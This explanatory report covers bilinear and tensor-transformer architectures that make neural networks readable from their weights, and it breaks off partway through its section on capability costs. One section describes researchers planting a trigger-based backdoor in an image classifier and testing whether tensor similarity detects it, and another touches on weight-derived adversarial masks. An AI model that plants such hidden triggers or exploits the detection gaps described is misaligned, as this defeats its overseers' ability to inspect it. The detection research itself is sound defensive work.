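# Are neural network architectures designed for weight-based interpretability worth adopting?

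## What is being proposed, and why would it make networks easier to understand?

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, the weights, are set by training on data. The finished network contains no readable account of how it reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to supply one by breaking a trained network into parts and explaining how the parts together produce the output. Most researchers in the field study networks as they are, but a small group has proposed changing the design. They would replace the few operations that ordinary algebra can't handle with multiplications, so that the whole network becomes a polynomial, an expression built only from sums and products of its inputs and weights. They hope researchers could then work out what the network does directly from its weights.

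### Layers, features and superposition

The proposal applies mainly to the transformer, the design behind current large language models. A transformer turns each word or piece of a word into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through two alternating kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information between positions in the text. For each position, they compute how much weight to give every earlier position and add up their contents in those proportions. Feed-forward layers, often called MLPs, work on one position at a time. A classic feed-forward layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple function to each number of the result separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. One such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical language model's parameters, according to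 *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023).

The function in the middle is an elementwise nonlinearity. Two matrix multiplications in a row amount to a single matrix multiplication, so without something nonlinear between them, a deep stack of feed-forward layers could do no more than a shallow one. The proposal therefore keeps a nonlinearity but changes which kind is used.

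Researchers use the word feature for a property that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". They usually look for features as directions in the space of activations, the numbers a network computes for a particular input. Features would be easy to read off if their directions were all at right angles to each other, but a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 such directions, and networks appear to represent more features than that. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this phenomenon, which is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up any active features whose directions overlap with it.

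Elementwise nonlinearities help a network tolerate interference between features. In the smallest example in the survey by Shi and colleagues, two features share one dimension, with one pushing the stored number up and the other pushing it down. If both are rarely active, they seldom occur together, and a ReLU on each side recovers both almost perfectly. A purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. This sharing, called superposition, is also one reason why a single neuron in a trained network often responds to several unrelated things, so studying the network one neuron at a time reveals little.

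### Reading activations and reading weights

Activation-based interpretability runs the network on sample data, records the activations and looks for structure in them. Its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder on activations from inside a language model, then used an automated procedure to score how well a verbal description fitted each feature. On average, the features scored better than individual neurons did.

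Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) object in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* that such a dictionary lists which features are present but doesn't explain how the layer formed them or what they do later in the network. The dictionary also depends on the data used to build it. For example, a backdoor, which is a behaviour trained into a network to appear only on a special trigger, may not show up in activations collected without that trigger. Good evaluation scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting point score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of the usual evaluations.

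Weight-based interpretability tries to explain a network from its parameters. The weights fix the network's behaviour on every possible input, including those nobody has tested, so a sound explanation of the weights would cover all of them. A purely linear layer is easy to interpret this way, because the matrix entry in row 5, column 9 is always the amount that input 9 contributes to output 5 per unit. An elementwise nonlinearity breaks this reading, because the same entry may matter a great deal on one input and not at all on the next. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) leaves out the feed-forward layers for this reason.

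### The formulas side by side

In the formulas below, x is the vector at one position, and X is the matrix whose rows are the vectors at all positions. D, L, R, Q, K and V are weight matrices. The sign ⊙ multiplies two vectors or matrices entry by entry, so [1, 2, 3] ⊙ [4, 5, 6] = [4, 10, 18]. Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, defined as swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The formulas omit biases, scaling factors and the mask that hides later positions.

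| Layer | Formula | Source of the nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer | D(ReLU(Lx)) | a cut-off at zero on each entry |
| SwiGLU | D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx) | a curve on each entry of one branch, then a product |
| Bilinear layer | D(Lx ⊙ Rx) | a product |
| Softmax attention | softmax(XQKᵀXᵀ) XV | exponentials and a division along each row |
| Bilinear attention | ((XQ₁K₁ᵀXᵀ) ⊙ (XQ₂K₂ᵀXᵀ)) XV | products |

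SwiGLU is the gated layer now common in competitive language models, and a bilinear layer is SwiGLU without the swish nonlinearity. Neither came from interpretability research. Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated layers in 2016, suggested in passing that the gate's nonlinearity could be dropped, and credited that bilinear form to Mnih and Hinton's 2007 work. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer tested several of these layers in a transformer. Because a gated layer needs three matrices and a ReLU layer needs two, he reduced the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count equal. The bilinear version predicted missing text better than the ReLU baseline and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Shazeer did not explain why the gated layers work.

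Attention needs a larger change. Softmax takes the row of scores that one position gives to all earlier positions, exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so every weight in the row depends on every score in it. Bilinear attention computes two tables of scores and multiplies them entry by entry. The weight between two positions then depends only on the vectors at those positions, though it may be negative and the weights in a row no longer sum to one. Each score contains two copies of the input, so the product of two scores contains four, and the values XV add a fifth. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes bilinear attention as a polynomial of degree 5, compared with degree 2 for a bilinear layer.

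### Sharkey's argument

Sharkey, then at the company Conjecture, wanted to know how a layer builds its output features from its input features. He rewrote the ReLU step as ReLU(Lx) = m(x) ⊙ Lx, where m(x) is a list of ones and zeros showing which entries of Lx are positive. All the nonlinearity is then in m(x), so explaining why one output feature appears and another does not requires explaining m(x). The only general way to obtain m(x) is to run the input through the layer and see which entries are positive. This makes the explanation circular, because it relies on the computation it is meant to explain. Sharkey called feature construction in such layers non-decomposable.

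In a bilinear layer, the same rewriting gives Lx ⊙ Rx = m(x) ⊙ Rx with m(x) = Lx, so the modifier is a linear function of the input. Suppose the input is a sum of features, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, where each d is a feature's direction and each a is how active that feature is. Multiplying out then gives a sum over all pairs of features. The term for features i and j is aᵢaⱼ times a vector that depends only on the weights and the two directions. Absent features have a = 0 and drop out. A researcher can therefore study the pairs one at a time and add up the results. Sharkey calls the bilinear layer "additively pairwise nonlinear" and the ReLU layer "fully nonlinear". In a ReLU layer, the contribution of one feature depends on all the others at once and does not split into a sum.

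Sharkey's larger hope, which he marked as speculative, was that we could understand a bilinear layer without listing all its features. Some researchers have conjectured that the number of features a layer can represent grows exponentially with its number of neurons, which would make them too numerous to list. But we can understand a computer program by reading its code, without listing every possible run, and Sharkey suggested that the rules by which a bilinear layer combines features might serve the same purpose. Removing the elementwise nonlinearity does not eliminate superposition, but the idea is to understand how the layer constructs features despite it.

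The argument also assumes, as he states openly, that people can make sense of linear maps of almost any size. Pairwise interactions are simple, but there are many of them. With 768 inputs, each output direction has 295,296 distinct pairs, counting each input paired with itself, so they have to be compressed somehow.

### One neuron worked by hand

Pearce and colleagues provided a compression method. They put the pairwise coefficients for one output direction in a square table, the interaction matrix Q, so that the output in that direction is xᵀQx. The entry in row i, column j measures how strongly inputs i and j act together. Because xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are equal, only the symmetric part of Q affects the output, so one can split each coefficient evenly between entries (i, j) and (j, i).

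Take the simplest interesting case, a neuron that computes x₁·x₂. One branch picks out x₁ and the other picks out x₂. The raw table is [[0, 1], [0, 0]], and its symmetric form is

Q = [[0, ½], [½, 0]].

A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that the matrix only stretches or flips, and each has a real eigenvalue giving the amount. Multiplying Q by (1, 1)/√2 returns half of the same vector, so that eigenvalue is ½. Multiplying Q by (1, −1)/√2 returns minus half of it, so the other is −½. The output is always the sum, over eigenvectors, of the eigenvalue times the squared overlap between the eigenvector and the input. Here that gives

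½ · ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ · ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁x₂.

With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the two terms are 25/4 and 1/4, and their difference is 6. If either input is zero, the terms are equal and cancel, so a sum of squares with mixed signs can behave like an AND. Pearce and colleagues found this kind of arrangement, with one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue, in how a small language model handles phrases like "not good".

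Finding eigenvectors is unnecessary for two inputs, but it may save a lot of work for 768. A few eigenvectors with large eigenvalues can stand in for the whole table if the remaining eigenvalues are close to zero, which has to be measured. The two-input example also shows a weakness in the method. A person would describe this neuron as multiplying x₁ by x₂, while its eigenvectors describe the sum and the difference of the inputs. Both descriptions are exact, but eigenvectors must be perpendicular to one another, and perpendicular directions may not line up with the concepts a human would pick. Pearce and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

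The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) agrees with the product x₁x₂ when each input is 0 or 1, since both give 1 if the inputs are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 leaves the neuron's output at 0 if x₂ is 0, increases it by ½ if x₂ is ½, and increases it by 1 if x₂ is 1. But if x₂ is 2, the output still rises by only 1, because the neuron was already past its threshold. No fixed coefficient for x₁ or for the pair describes this effect.

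In the product x₁·x₂, the effect of one input also depends on the other, but this dependence always has the same form and is unaffected by other inputs. Adding a third input to the ReLU neuron gives ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1), where the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ is how much switching both from 0 to 1 adds beyond the two separate switches. This joint effect is 1 when x₃ is 0, ½ when x₃ is ½, and zero when x₃ is 1 or −1. Describing how x₁ and x₂ interact therefore requires specifying x₃, and a real layer has hundreds of further inputs to specify. In a bilinear layer, the joint effect of the same two switches is twice the off-diagonal entry of Q, whatever the other inputs are.

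*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes the same contrast geometrically. A ReLU layer divides the space of inputs into regions with flat sides and acts as a linear map (plus a constant) inside each one, so it is easy to analyze within a single region. But a layer with thousands of hidden entries has an enormous number of regions, and an analysis of one may not hold in a neighboring region.

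### From one layer to a tensor transformer

Sharkey's note was purely theoretical and covered only feed-forward layers. He wrote out a one-layer transformer with a bilinear feed-forward layer as a sum of paths from input to output, but the attention still used softmax. Experiments followed in *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), which applied the eigenvector method to shallow image classifiers and small language models. A longer paper later that year, with Oramas and Sharkey as co-authors, extended this work.

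Those methods analysed one layer at a time. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, stacked bilinear layers and analysed the stack as a single object. This works because feeding a polynomial into a polynomial gives another polynomial, but the degree doubles with each layer, reaching 8 after three layers and 4,096 after twelve. An unmodified stack would produce only terms of the highest degree, which suits real problems badly, so Dooms and colleagues append a constant 1 to the input. Multiplying by the 1 lets the stack also produce lower-degree terms, down to linear ones.

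Deep networks therefore lose part of the benefit Sharkey argued for. Each layer is pairwise in its own inputs, but the network as a whole is not pairwise in the words of the text, and its polynomial has far too many terms to write out. Advocates avoid writing it out by treating the network as a tensor network, a large multi-dimensional table of coefficients (a tensor) stored as many small tables with instructions for joining them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues work through the small tables layer by layer to compute certain properties of the full table, including a measure of how similar two whole networks are. How much these measurements help people understand a network is a separate question.

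Attention layers were the last to be redesigned. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models of about 500 million parameters with both bilinear layers and bilinear attention, a combination called a tensor transformer. These models are not entirely polynomial, because Riggs normalises the queries and keys inside the attention. He describes this step as a small part of the model that he would like to work around.

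### Three claims in dispute

The boldest claim is that developers should use these architectures for frontier models, the most capable ones. Pearce and colleagues came close to this claim when they wrote that bilinear layers could replace conventional ones in transformers "with minimal cost". Riggs is more guarded. If tensor transformers scale much worse than standard ones (his example is 50%), he doubts that anyone will deploy them at the frontier, and he looks instead to smaller, single-task models where reliability is worth paying for. Adoption therefore depends mainly on capability and money rather than on the quality of the mathematics.

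A more modest claim is that researchers should study small models of this kind whether or not anyone deploys them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that even if these models perform too poorly to give anyone a reason to adopt them, they would still "earn their place as test beds". This claim depends on whether researchers would learn more from a year spent on a small tensor transformer than from a year spent on a small standard one.

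The remaining claim is that what researchers learn from polynomial models also holds for standard networks. This would hardly matter if frontier developers switched to polynomial models. If they do not, the case for these models depends mostly on it, because work on test beds can inform the safety of deployed standard systems only so far as its findings transfer. The formulas give some reason for optimism, since SwiGLU differs from a bilinear layer only by a swish function. But Sharkey argues that this kind of function stops a layer from splitting into pairs. For findings to transfer, the swish must have rather little effect on what the network computes, even though it makes the network much harder to analyze. This is possible, but we cannot tell from the formulas alone.

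## What can researchers do with these models that they cannot do with standard ones?

The clearest results come from small image classifiers. Pearce and colleagues trained networks with a single bilinear layer on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They tried to identify from the weights which patterns each network uses to recognize each digit.

For the digit 5, the researchers took the output direction that raises the network's score for "5", computed the interaction matrix for that direction and found its eigenvectors. They mapped each eigenvector back to the pixels and drew positive values in blue and negative values in red. An image activates an eigenvector strongly if its ink falls on the blue areas or the red areas, but ink on both cancels out. The two most important positive eigenvectors for 5 respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions,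 and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors lower the score when an image contains something a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve at the top right.

Each digit had 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction were far from zero. In an earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues found that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Networks that started from different random weights also ended up with similar pictures. The cosine similarity between their top eigenvectors was between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This is encouraging, because researchers could learn little about how such networks work in general from an explanation that changed with every training run.

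Researchers can also use the pictures to spot overfitting, where a network memorises chance details of its training data. In networks trained without precautions against this, the top eigenvectors put a lot of weight on stray pixels near the edge of the image, which digits rarely reach. Adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits, so the readable weights came from the training method as well as the architecture.

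A 2023 puzzle allows a rough comparison between bilinear and standard networks. Stephen Casper published a standard network that sorted MNIST images by a hidden rule and challenged others to find the rule. The network answered "true" for images close to one picture of a 1, or to that picture with light and dark swapped. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the puzzle, but they needed several methods, the original data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the target. The task somewhat favors the bilinear network, because each eigenvector's contribution depends on the square of its overlap with the image. That square is large for both a picture and its negative, so a single eigenvector computes almost exactly the hidden rule.

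Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to attack their networks with adversarial masks, which are patterns that make a classifier misread an image when laid over it. Attackers usually find such patterns by running the network many times and adjusting the pattern as they go, but Pearce and colleagues calculated theirs from the weights without running the network. Because the eigenvectors overlap, they computed for each one a pattern that activates it and leaves the other leading eigenvectors at zero. These masks reduced accuracy more than shuffled versions did, and the mistakes shifted towards the intended digit. Standard networks are also easy to fool, but this attack is useful as a check on the eigenvectors, because the researchers used them to predict correctly how the network would fail.

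### Language models

The eigenvector method needs an output direction to start from. A digit classifier provides ten, one per digit, but a layer in the middle of a deep language model has no labelled outputs.

One-layer models avoid the problem because their only layer feeds directly into the prediction of the next word. Pearce and colleagues trained one on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and read from its weights which word combinations lead it to predict a quotation mark. In one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights were for a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or colon. Elhage and colleagues had read similar patterns from small standard transformers in 2021, but only from the attention layers. If the feed-forward layer is bilinear, researchers can include its contribution too.

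For a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues had to find output directions another way. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations entering and leaving the feed-forward layers, then rewrote a layer's weights in terms of the resulting features. The rewritten weights contain one number for every combination of two input features and one output feature.

Their main example is a circuit, a small group of connected parts with a recognisable function, that handles negation. One output feature becomes active on words like "not", but only in contexts that would otherwise lead to a negative word, and it makes words like "good" more likely to follow. In the weights, features for negative sentiment interact strongly with features for negation, and neither kind interacts much with itself. The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, so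 the circuit works much like the x₁x₂ neuron in the previous section. When only a sentiment feature is active, the contributions of the two eigenvectors cancel out, and adding a negation makes the positive contribution larger.

A prediction from these two eigenvectors correlated at 0.66 with the feature's real activation, or at 0.76 on only the inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variance, so the two eigenvectors show roughly what the circuit does but leave more than half of the variation in the feature's activation unexplained. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit.

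They also tested whether such simplicity is common in two larger models, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, trained on web text. On inputs where a feature was active, predictions from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. This is the best evidence so far that the weights of a bilinear layer have a simple structure in models that handle ordinary text.

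The result depends heavily on the autoencoder, however. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer of the larger model, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation, using two eigenvectors, rose from 0.17 for the shortest training to 0.59 for the longest. The usual measures of autoencoder quality barely changed, with reconstruction error falling only from 0.17 to 0.15. Perhaps longer training finds the directions that the layer really computes, and these happen to be simple. But a researcher could not tell from the usual measures whether an autoencoder had reached that point.

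In these deeper language models, researchers can use the weights to see how features combine, but they still need data to determine which features to look at. This weakens the previous section's argument about backdoors. If a backdoor never fires on the autoencoder's training text, the autoencoder will probably have no feature for it, so nobody will compute the matching interaction matrix. Pearce and colleagues do offer a method that finds important output directions from the weights alone. In an MNIST network, the leading direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from digits with a strong horizontal one, mainly 5. They did not find the results more interpretable than those of the digit-by-digit analysis.

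### Several layers at once

A layer can look complicated on its own even if the rest of the network uses only a simple part of it. Dooms and colleagues therefore analysed whole stacks of bilinear layers, which they call χ-nets. Their main example has three layers and recognises house numbers in SVHN, a set of street photographs that is harder than MNIST. It reached about 85% accuracy, roughly two points below a comparable ReLU network.

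Their algorithm first works forward from the input, rewriting each layer so that its directions are perpendicular and of equal length. It moves whatever is left over into the next layer, so the network still computes the same function. It then works backward from the output, measuring how much each direction contributes to the coefficients of the whole polynomial. Finally, it deletes the directions that contribute least. A direction that looks prominent within its own layer can therefore be deleted if later layers give it little weight.

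Dooms and colleagues could delete about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. When they analysed each layer separately with a standard method, the connections between layers seemed to use between 83 and 229 effective dimensions. When they analysed the whole network together, they found only between 2 and 13, a simpler structure that the layer-by-layer analysis had missed.

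The decomposition also showed why this network was easy to read. In the first two layers, about 90% of the weight, measured by coefficient size, was on products with the constant 1, which are linear terms. These layers mostly add up edge detectors and fragments of digits, and nearly all the real multiplication happens in the last layer. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels almost as if the network had only one layer, and the results looked like digits. This shortcut would not work in a network that multiplies in every layer, and the researchers expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

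The method guarantees that deleting dimensions changes the polynomial's coefficients by no more than a chosen amount. Dooms and colleagues left a similar guarantee for the network's loss, the measure of its errors, to future work. The method's computing requirements also limit its use on large models, since doubling a network's width multiplies the running time by sixteen and the memory by eight.

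### Comparing two networks without data

Researchers often want to know whether two networks, or two versions of one network, compute the same thing. Comparing their outputs on test data can miss a behaviour that the data never trigger. Comparing their weights directly is also unreliable, because very different weights can give the same function. For instance, doubling the weight matrix L in a bilinear layer and halving R, or swapping the two, leaves the output unchanged.

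The tensor similarity of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoids both problems for polynomial networks. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Describe each network as a table of coefficients, one for every product of inputs.
2. Average the coefficients that belong to the same product in a different order, such as x₁x₂ and x₂x₁. Two networks then have identical tables exactly when they compute the same polynomial.
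3. Multiply matching entries of the two tables, add up the results and divide by the sizes of the tables. The score lies between −1 and 1, and it equals 1 only if one network's output is always a positive multiple of the other's.
4. Weight the entries so that the score reflects the networks' average agreement on Gaussian inputs, random inputs whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve.

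As a formula, the score for networks A and B is

E[A(x)·B(x)] / √(E[|A(x)|²] · E[|B(x)|²]),

where E is the average over Gaussian inputs. For polynomials, a known theorem gives these averages directly from the coefficients, so nobody has to sample any inputs.

Suppose network A computes x₁x₂, network B computes x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and x₃ is zero in all the test data. The two networks give identical outputs on every test input. But E[A·B] is 1, E[A²] is 1 and E[B²] is 2, so their tensor similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The extra term lowers the score even though it is zero on every test input.

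For deep networks, the method works one layer at a time instead of building the full table. It carries forward a small matrix that records how the layers so far overlap, and each bilinear layer takes only a few matrix multiplications.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether this could detect a backdoor. They trained a one-layer bilinear network on SVHN, then continued training after stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labelling those images "9". The backdoor worked on 96% of stamped images, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then compared saved versions of the network from before and after the backdoor training. They measured separation as the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups, so a higher number means the two groups are easier to tell apart.

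| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Outputs on stamped images give the clearest signal, but only someone who already knows the trigger can use them. Among the methods that don't require that knowledge, tensor similarity did best, and it also pointed to the digit under attack. The test is easy in other respects, because it compares versions of one network from before and after the attack, whereas someone inspecting a finished model may have no clean version for comparison. The score also shows only that something changed, not what changed, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues accept that they demonstrated detection more thoroughly than they traced changes to particular components.

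Harmless training changes weights too, so a useful detector must not react to every change. Another of their experiments gives some evidence that this is possible. They added the digit 9 to a network's training data, trained further on the same data, removed the 9s and then put them back. The part of the network responsible for "9" changed little during the further training, and returned to roughly its earlier state when they removed the 9s.

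They also applied the method to a very small language model with two layers of bilinear attention, no feed-forward layers and about 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity divided the model's training into distinct phases that the other measures did not clearly separate. They did not work out what changed in the model between these phases.

Tensor similarity is also limited by its reliance on Gaussian inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested this on a toy task, finding the second-largest of four numbers, with nine kinds of input. On eight of them, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with how similarly the networks behaved on the actual inputs. The correlation dropped to 0.61 when one of the four numbers was always −10. That number was never the correct answer, so many of the networks' weights had no effect in practice but still counted in the score. On six of the nine kinds of input,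 the networks also got about half the answers right or fewer, because a single bilinear layer without a constant term gives the same output for x and −x.

Ordinary text probably resembles the −10 case more than the other eight, since only a tiny share of possible word sequences ever occurs. The score covers unlikely inputs, which helps when looking for backdoors because triggers are unlikely by design. This is a drawback when checking whether two models treat normal text alike. The definition allows other weightings, including ones based on real data, but those would make the comparison depend on data.

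In deep networks, a low similarity score doesn't prove that two networks differ, although a score of 1 still proves that they agree up to scale. Merging all equivalent coefficients would require the full table, so the method merges them only within each layer. For example, suppose one two-layer network computes (x₁x₂)·(x₃x₄) and another computes (x₁x₃)·(x₂x₄). Both give x₁x₂x₃x₄, but their first layers form different products, so the method gives them a similarity of zero. This limitation matters most for networks trained separately, which may compute the same result in different ways.

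### How much of this is possible with standard networks?

The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that a feed-forward layer with an elementwise nonlinearity has no equivalent table of coefficients. Researchers can stack the layer's three matrices into a single block of numbers, but the block does not describe what the layer does to its input.

*TensorLens* (2026) comes closer by rewriting an entire standard transformer as one large tensor that acts linearly on the input. But this tensor depends on the input, so researchers must compute a new one for each text. It can help explain how a model handled a particular text, whereas the coefficients of a polynomial network apply to every text.

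Researchers can also approximately decompose the weights of standard networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weight matrices into components and measures how strongly they interfere with one another at the layer's nonlinearity. In the first layer, most of these interactions were weak compared with a component's effect on itself. Another layer had many more strong interactions, possibly because the decomposition went wrong. In a bilinear layer, such interactions can be calculated exactly.

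The exact form makes some other calculations easy. Researchers sometimes steer a model by adding a fixed vector s to its activations. In a bilinear layer, the output along a given direction then becomes

(x + s)ᵀQ(x + s) = xᵀQx + 2sᵀQx + sᵀQs.

The last term depends only on the weights and s, and the middle term is linear in x. With ReLU, s may push some entries past their thresholds, and x determines which ones. Riggs made this point about steering in a discussion of *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, but noted that a researcher cannot tell from the weights alone how s will interact with a particular input.

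Doubling the input to a bilinear layer quadruples its output without changing the output's direction, which Riggs also counts as an advantage. This holds only for the layer by itself, because transformers add each layer's output to its input. The two parts grow at different rates, so the direction of the sum changes.

Pearce and colleagues suggest that researchers could also prove limits on what a layer can do. If a researcher keeps only the eigenvalues of an interaction matrix that are largest in magnitude, the error on any input x is at most the magnitude of the largest discarded eigenvalue times the squared length of x. This bound holds even for inputs that nobody has tested. Extending it to a whole language model would be much harder, because errors in one layer feed into the next.

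Researchers can get some of the benefit without changing the model. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) put the multiplications into the autoencoder, trained it on a language model's activations, and then studied its weights. This revealed curved arrangements that a search for single directions could miss, such as a circle formed by the first digits of years. A later paper, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), reports that the individual components were inconsistent but the subspace they covered together was stable. The method still needs activations from sample data, and it shows what a model represents but not how its layers compute it. However, developers only need to provide access to those activations.

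### Exact but hard to read

An exact polynomial can have too many coefficients to be useful as an explanation. L bilinear layers can reach degree 2ᴸ, so the number of distinct coefficients for each output grows very fast. With 768 inputs, it rises from about 296,000 for one layer to about 15 billion for two and 3 × 10¹⁸ for three. Attention makes it grow even faster, because a bilinear attention layer followed by a bilinear feed-forward layer can multiply the degree by ten. Twelve such pairs could reach a degree of a trillion.

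Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into this problem in 2022 when it tried to explain standard networks by splitting them into terms of different degrees. In the discussion of *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs said the same approach would fail on tensor transformers because the number of terms grows exponentially. The eigenvector method has a similar problem when applied layer after layer, because each eigenvector in one layer leads to a new set in the layer below. Even a two-layer network of width 300 has up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each output. Pearce and colleagues doubted that this layer-by-layer approach would be useful for realistic models.

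Compression helps, but people still have to interpret the remaining pieces, and some pieces have several meanings at once. In the one-layer story model, Pearce and colleagues examined the eigenvectors behind the word "swim". One responded clearly to aquatic animals. But the most important positive eigenvector responded both to phrases like "love to", which could precede any verb, and to putting on clothes, apparently because "swim" can begin "swimsuit". Bilinear layers also still have superposition, which makes interpretation harder. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* names superposition as a main obstacle to reading weights directly.

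*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation should be faithful, meaning that it matches what the parts of the model compute, and short enough for a person to use. Describing a component as "a mathematical function" is correct but uninformative. A polynomial architecture makes faithfulness much easier to achieve and check, but brevity depends on what the network has learned and on finding a good way to divide it up.

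So far, the combination of the two is easiest to find where researchers already know the answer. Riggs's 2026 project proposal, *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages*, describes a tensor transformer trained on an invented language with simple rules. For example, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%, and this pattern is visible in the weights. The language also has four rules linking words further apart, and two of them are easy to spot in the attention weights. The other two appear as negative numbers, because a later negative weight turns them positive again. A researcher who didn't already know the rules could easily misread these two.

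Riggs has not managed the same with ordinary language. He wrote in 2026 that he could not yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, a model of about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, and so could not present such models as a safe alternative. He was still having trouble even with some toy algorithmic tasks. He argues that tensor transformers are the easier case, so a researcher who fails to interpret them is confused about something fundamental, but at least about an object that is easy to analyse. This is a reasonable argument for studying these models but a weaker one for deploying them, because a developer who gave up capability for interpretability would expect someone to be able to interpret the result.

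## How much capability does the switch cost?

A full switch changes both the feed-forward layers and the attention, but the feed-forward change has been tested more. Researchers have compared bilinear feed-forward layers with standard ones several times since 2020 and found small gaps. The main evidence on bilinear attention is one set of runs by Riggs, who gives several reasons to treat the results with caution.

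Most of these comparisons measure loss. For a language model, this is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that was actually there. Lower is better, and a loss 0.01 higher means the model typically gave that text about 1% less probability.

### Bilinear layers

The oldest figures come from Shazeer (2020), who trained transformers to fill in missing segments of web text. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) repeated the test at 223 million parameters in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, which tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer. In the table below, ReGLU is SwiGLU with ReLU in place of swish.

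| Feed-forward layer | Final loss, Shazeer | Final loss, Fedus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.838 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 1.803 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 1.798 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 1.789 |

Models in the same column have about the same number of parameters and use about the same amount of computation. The bilinear layer was 0.012 worse than SwiGLU in the first set of runs and 0.009 worse in the second. It achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU in the first set and about 80% in the second.

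Gaps this small could be due to chance, so both teams also ran shorter versions of each experiment several times. In Shazeer's short runs, SwiGLU led by 0.016, with standard deviations across runs of 0.005 for bilinear and 0.010 for SwiGLU. In the short runs by Fedus and colleagues, SwiGLU led by 0.022, with standard deviations of 0.005 or less. SwiGLU's lead is probably real. The order of bilinear and ReGLU differs between the two columns, probably by chance.

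The two sets of runs are not fully independent, because Shazeer co-authored the second paper and both teams built on the same software. Fedus and colleagues noticed that several of the changes that worked in their tests came from the codebase they were using.

Results on particular tasks are noisier. After further training on language-understanding tests, Shazeer's bilinear model scored 83.8 on the GLUE collection, the same as ReLU and about half a point below SwiGLU. On the harder SuperGLUE, it scored 73.8, about a point above ReLU and 0.75 below SwiGLU. It got the most exact matches of any variant on SQuAD, a question-answering test. Fedus and colleagues found no gain over ReLU in English-to-German translation, where the bilinear layer scored 26.5, ReLU 26.6 and SwiGLU 27.0.

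A loss gap is easier to judge when expressed as the extra training needed to close it. Over the last three doublings of training length, the bilinear model's loss fell by roughly 0.10 per doubling in Shazeer's runs and 0.12 in the later ones. At those rates, it would need about 8% more training to match SwiGLU's loss in Shazeer's runs and 5% more in the later ones. These are probably underestimates, since loss falls more slowly towards the end of training.

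Pearce and colleagues measured the effect on capability more directly. They trained six-layer models with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories and compared the layer types after the same number of passes through the data and after the same training time.

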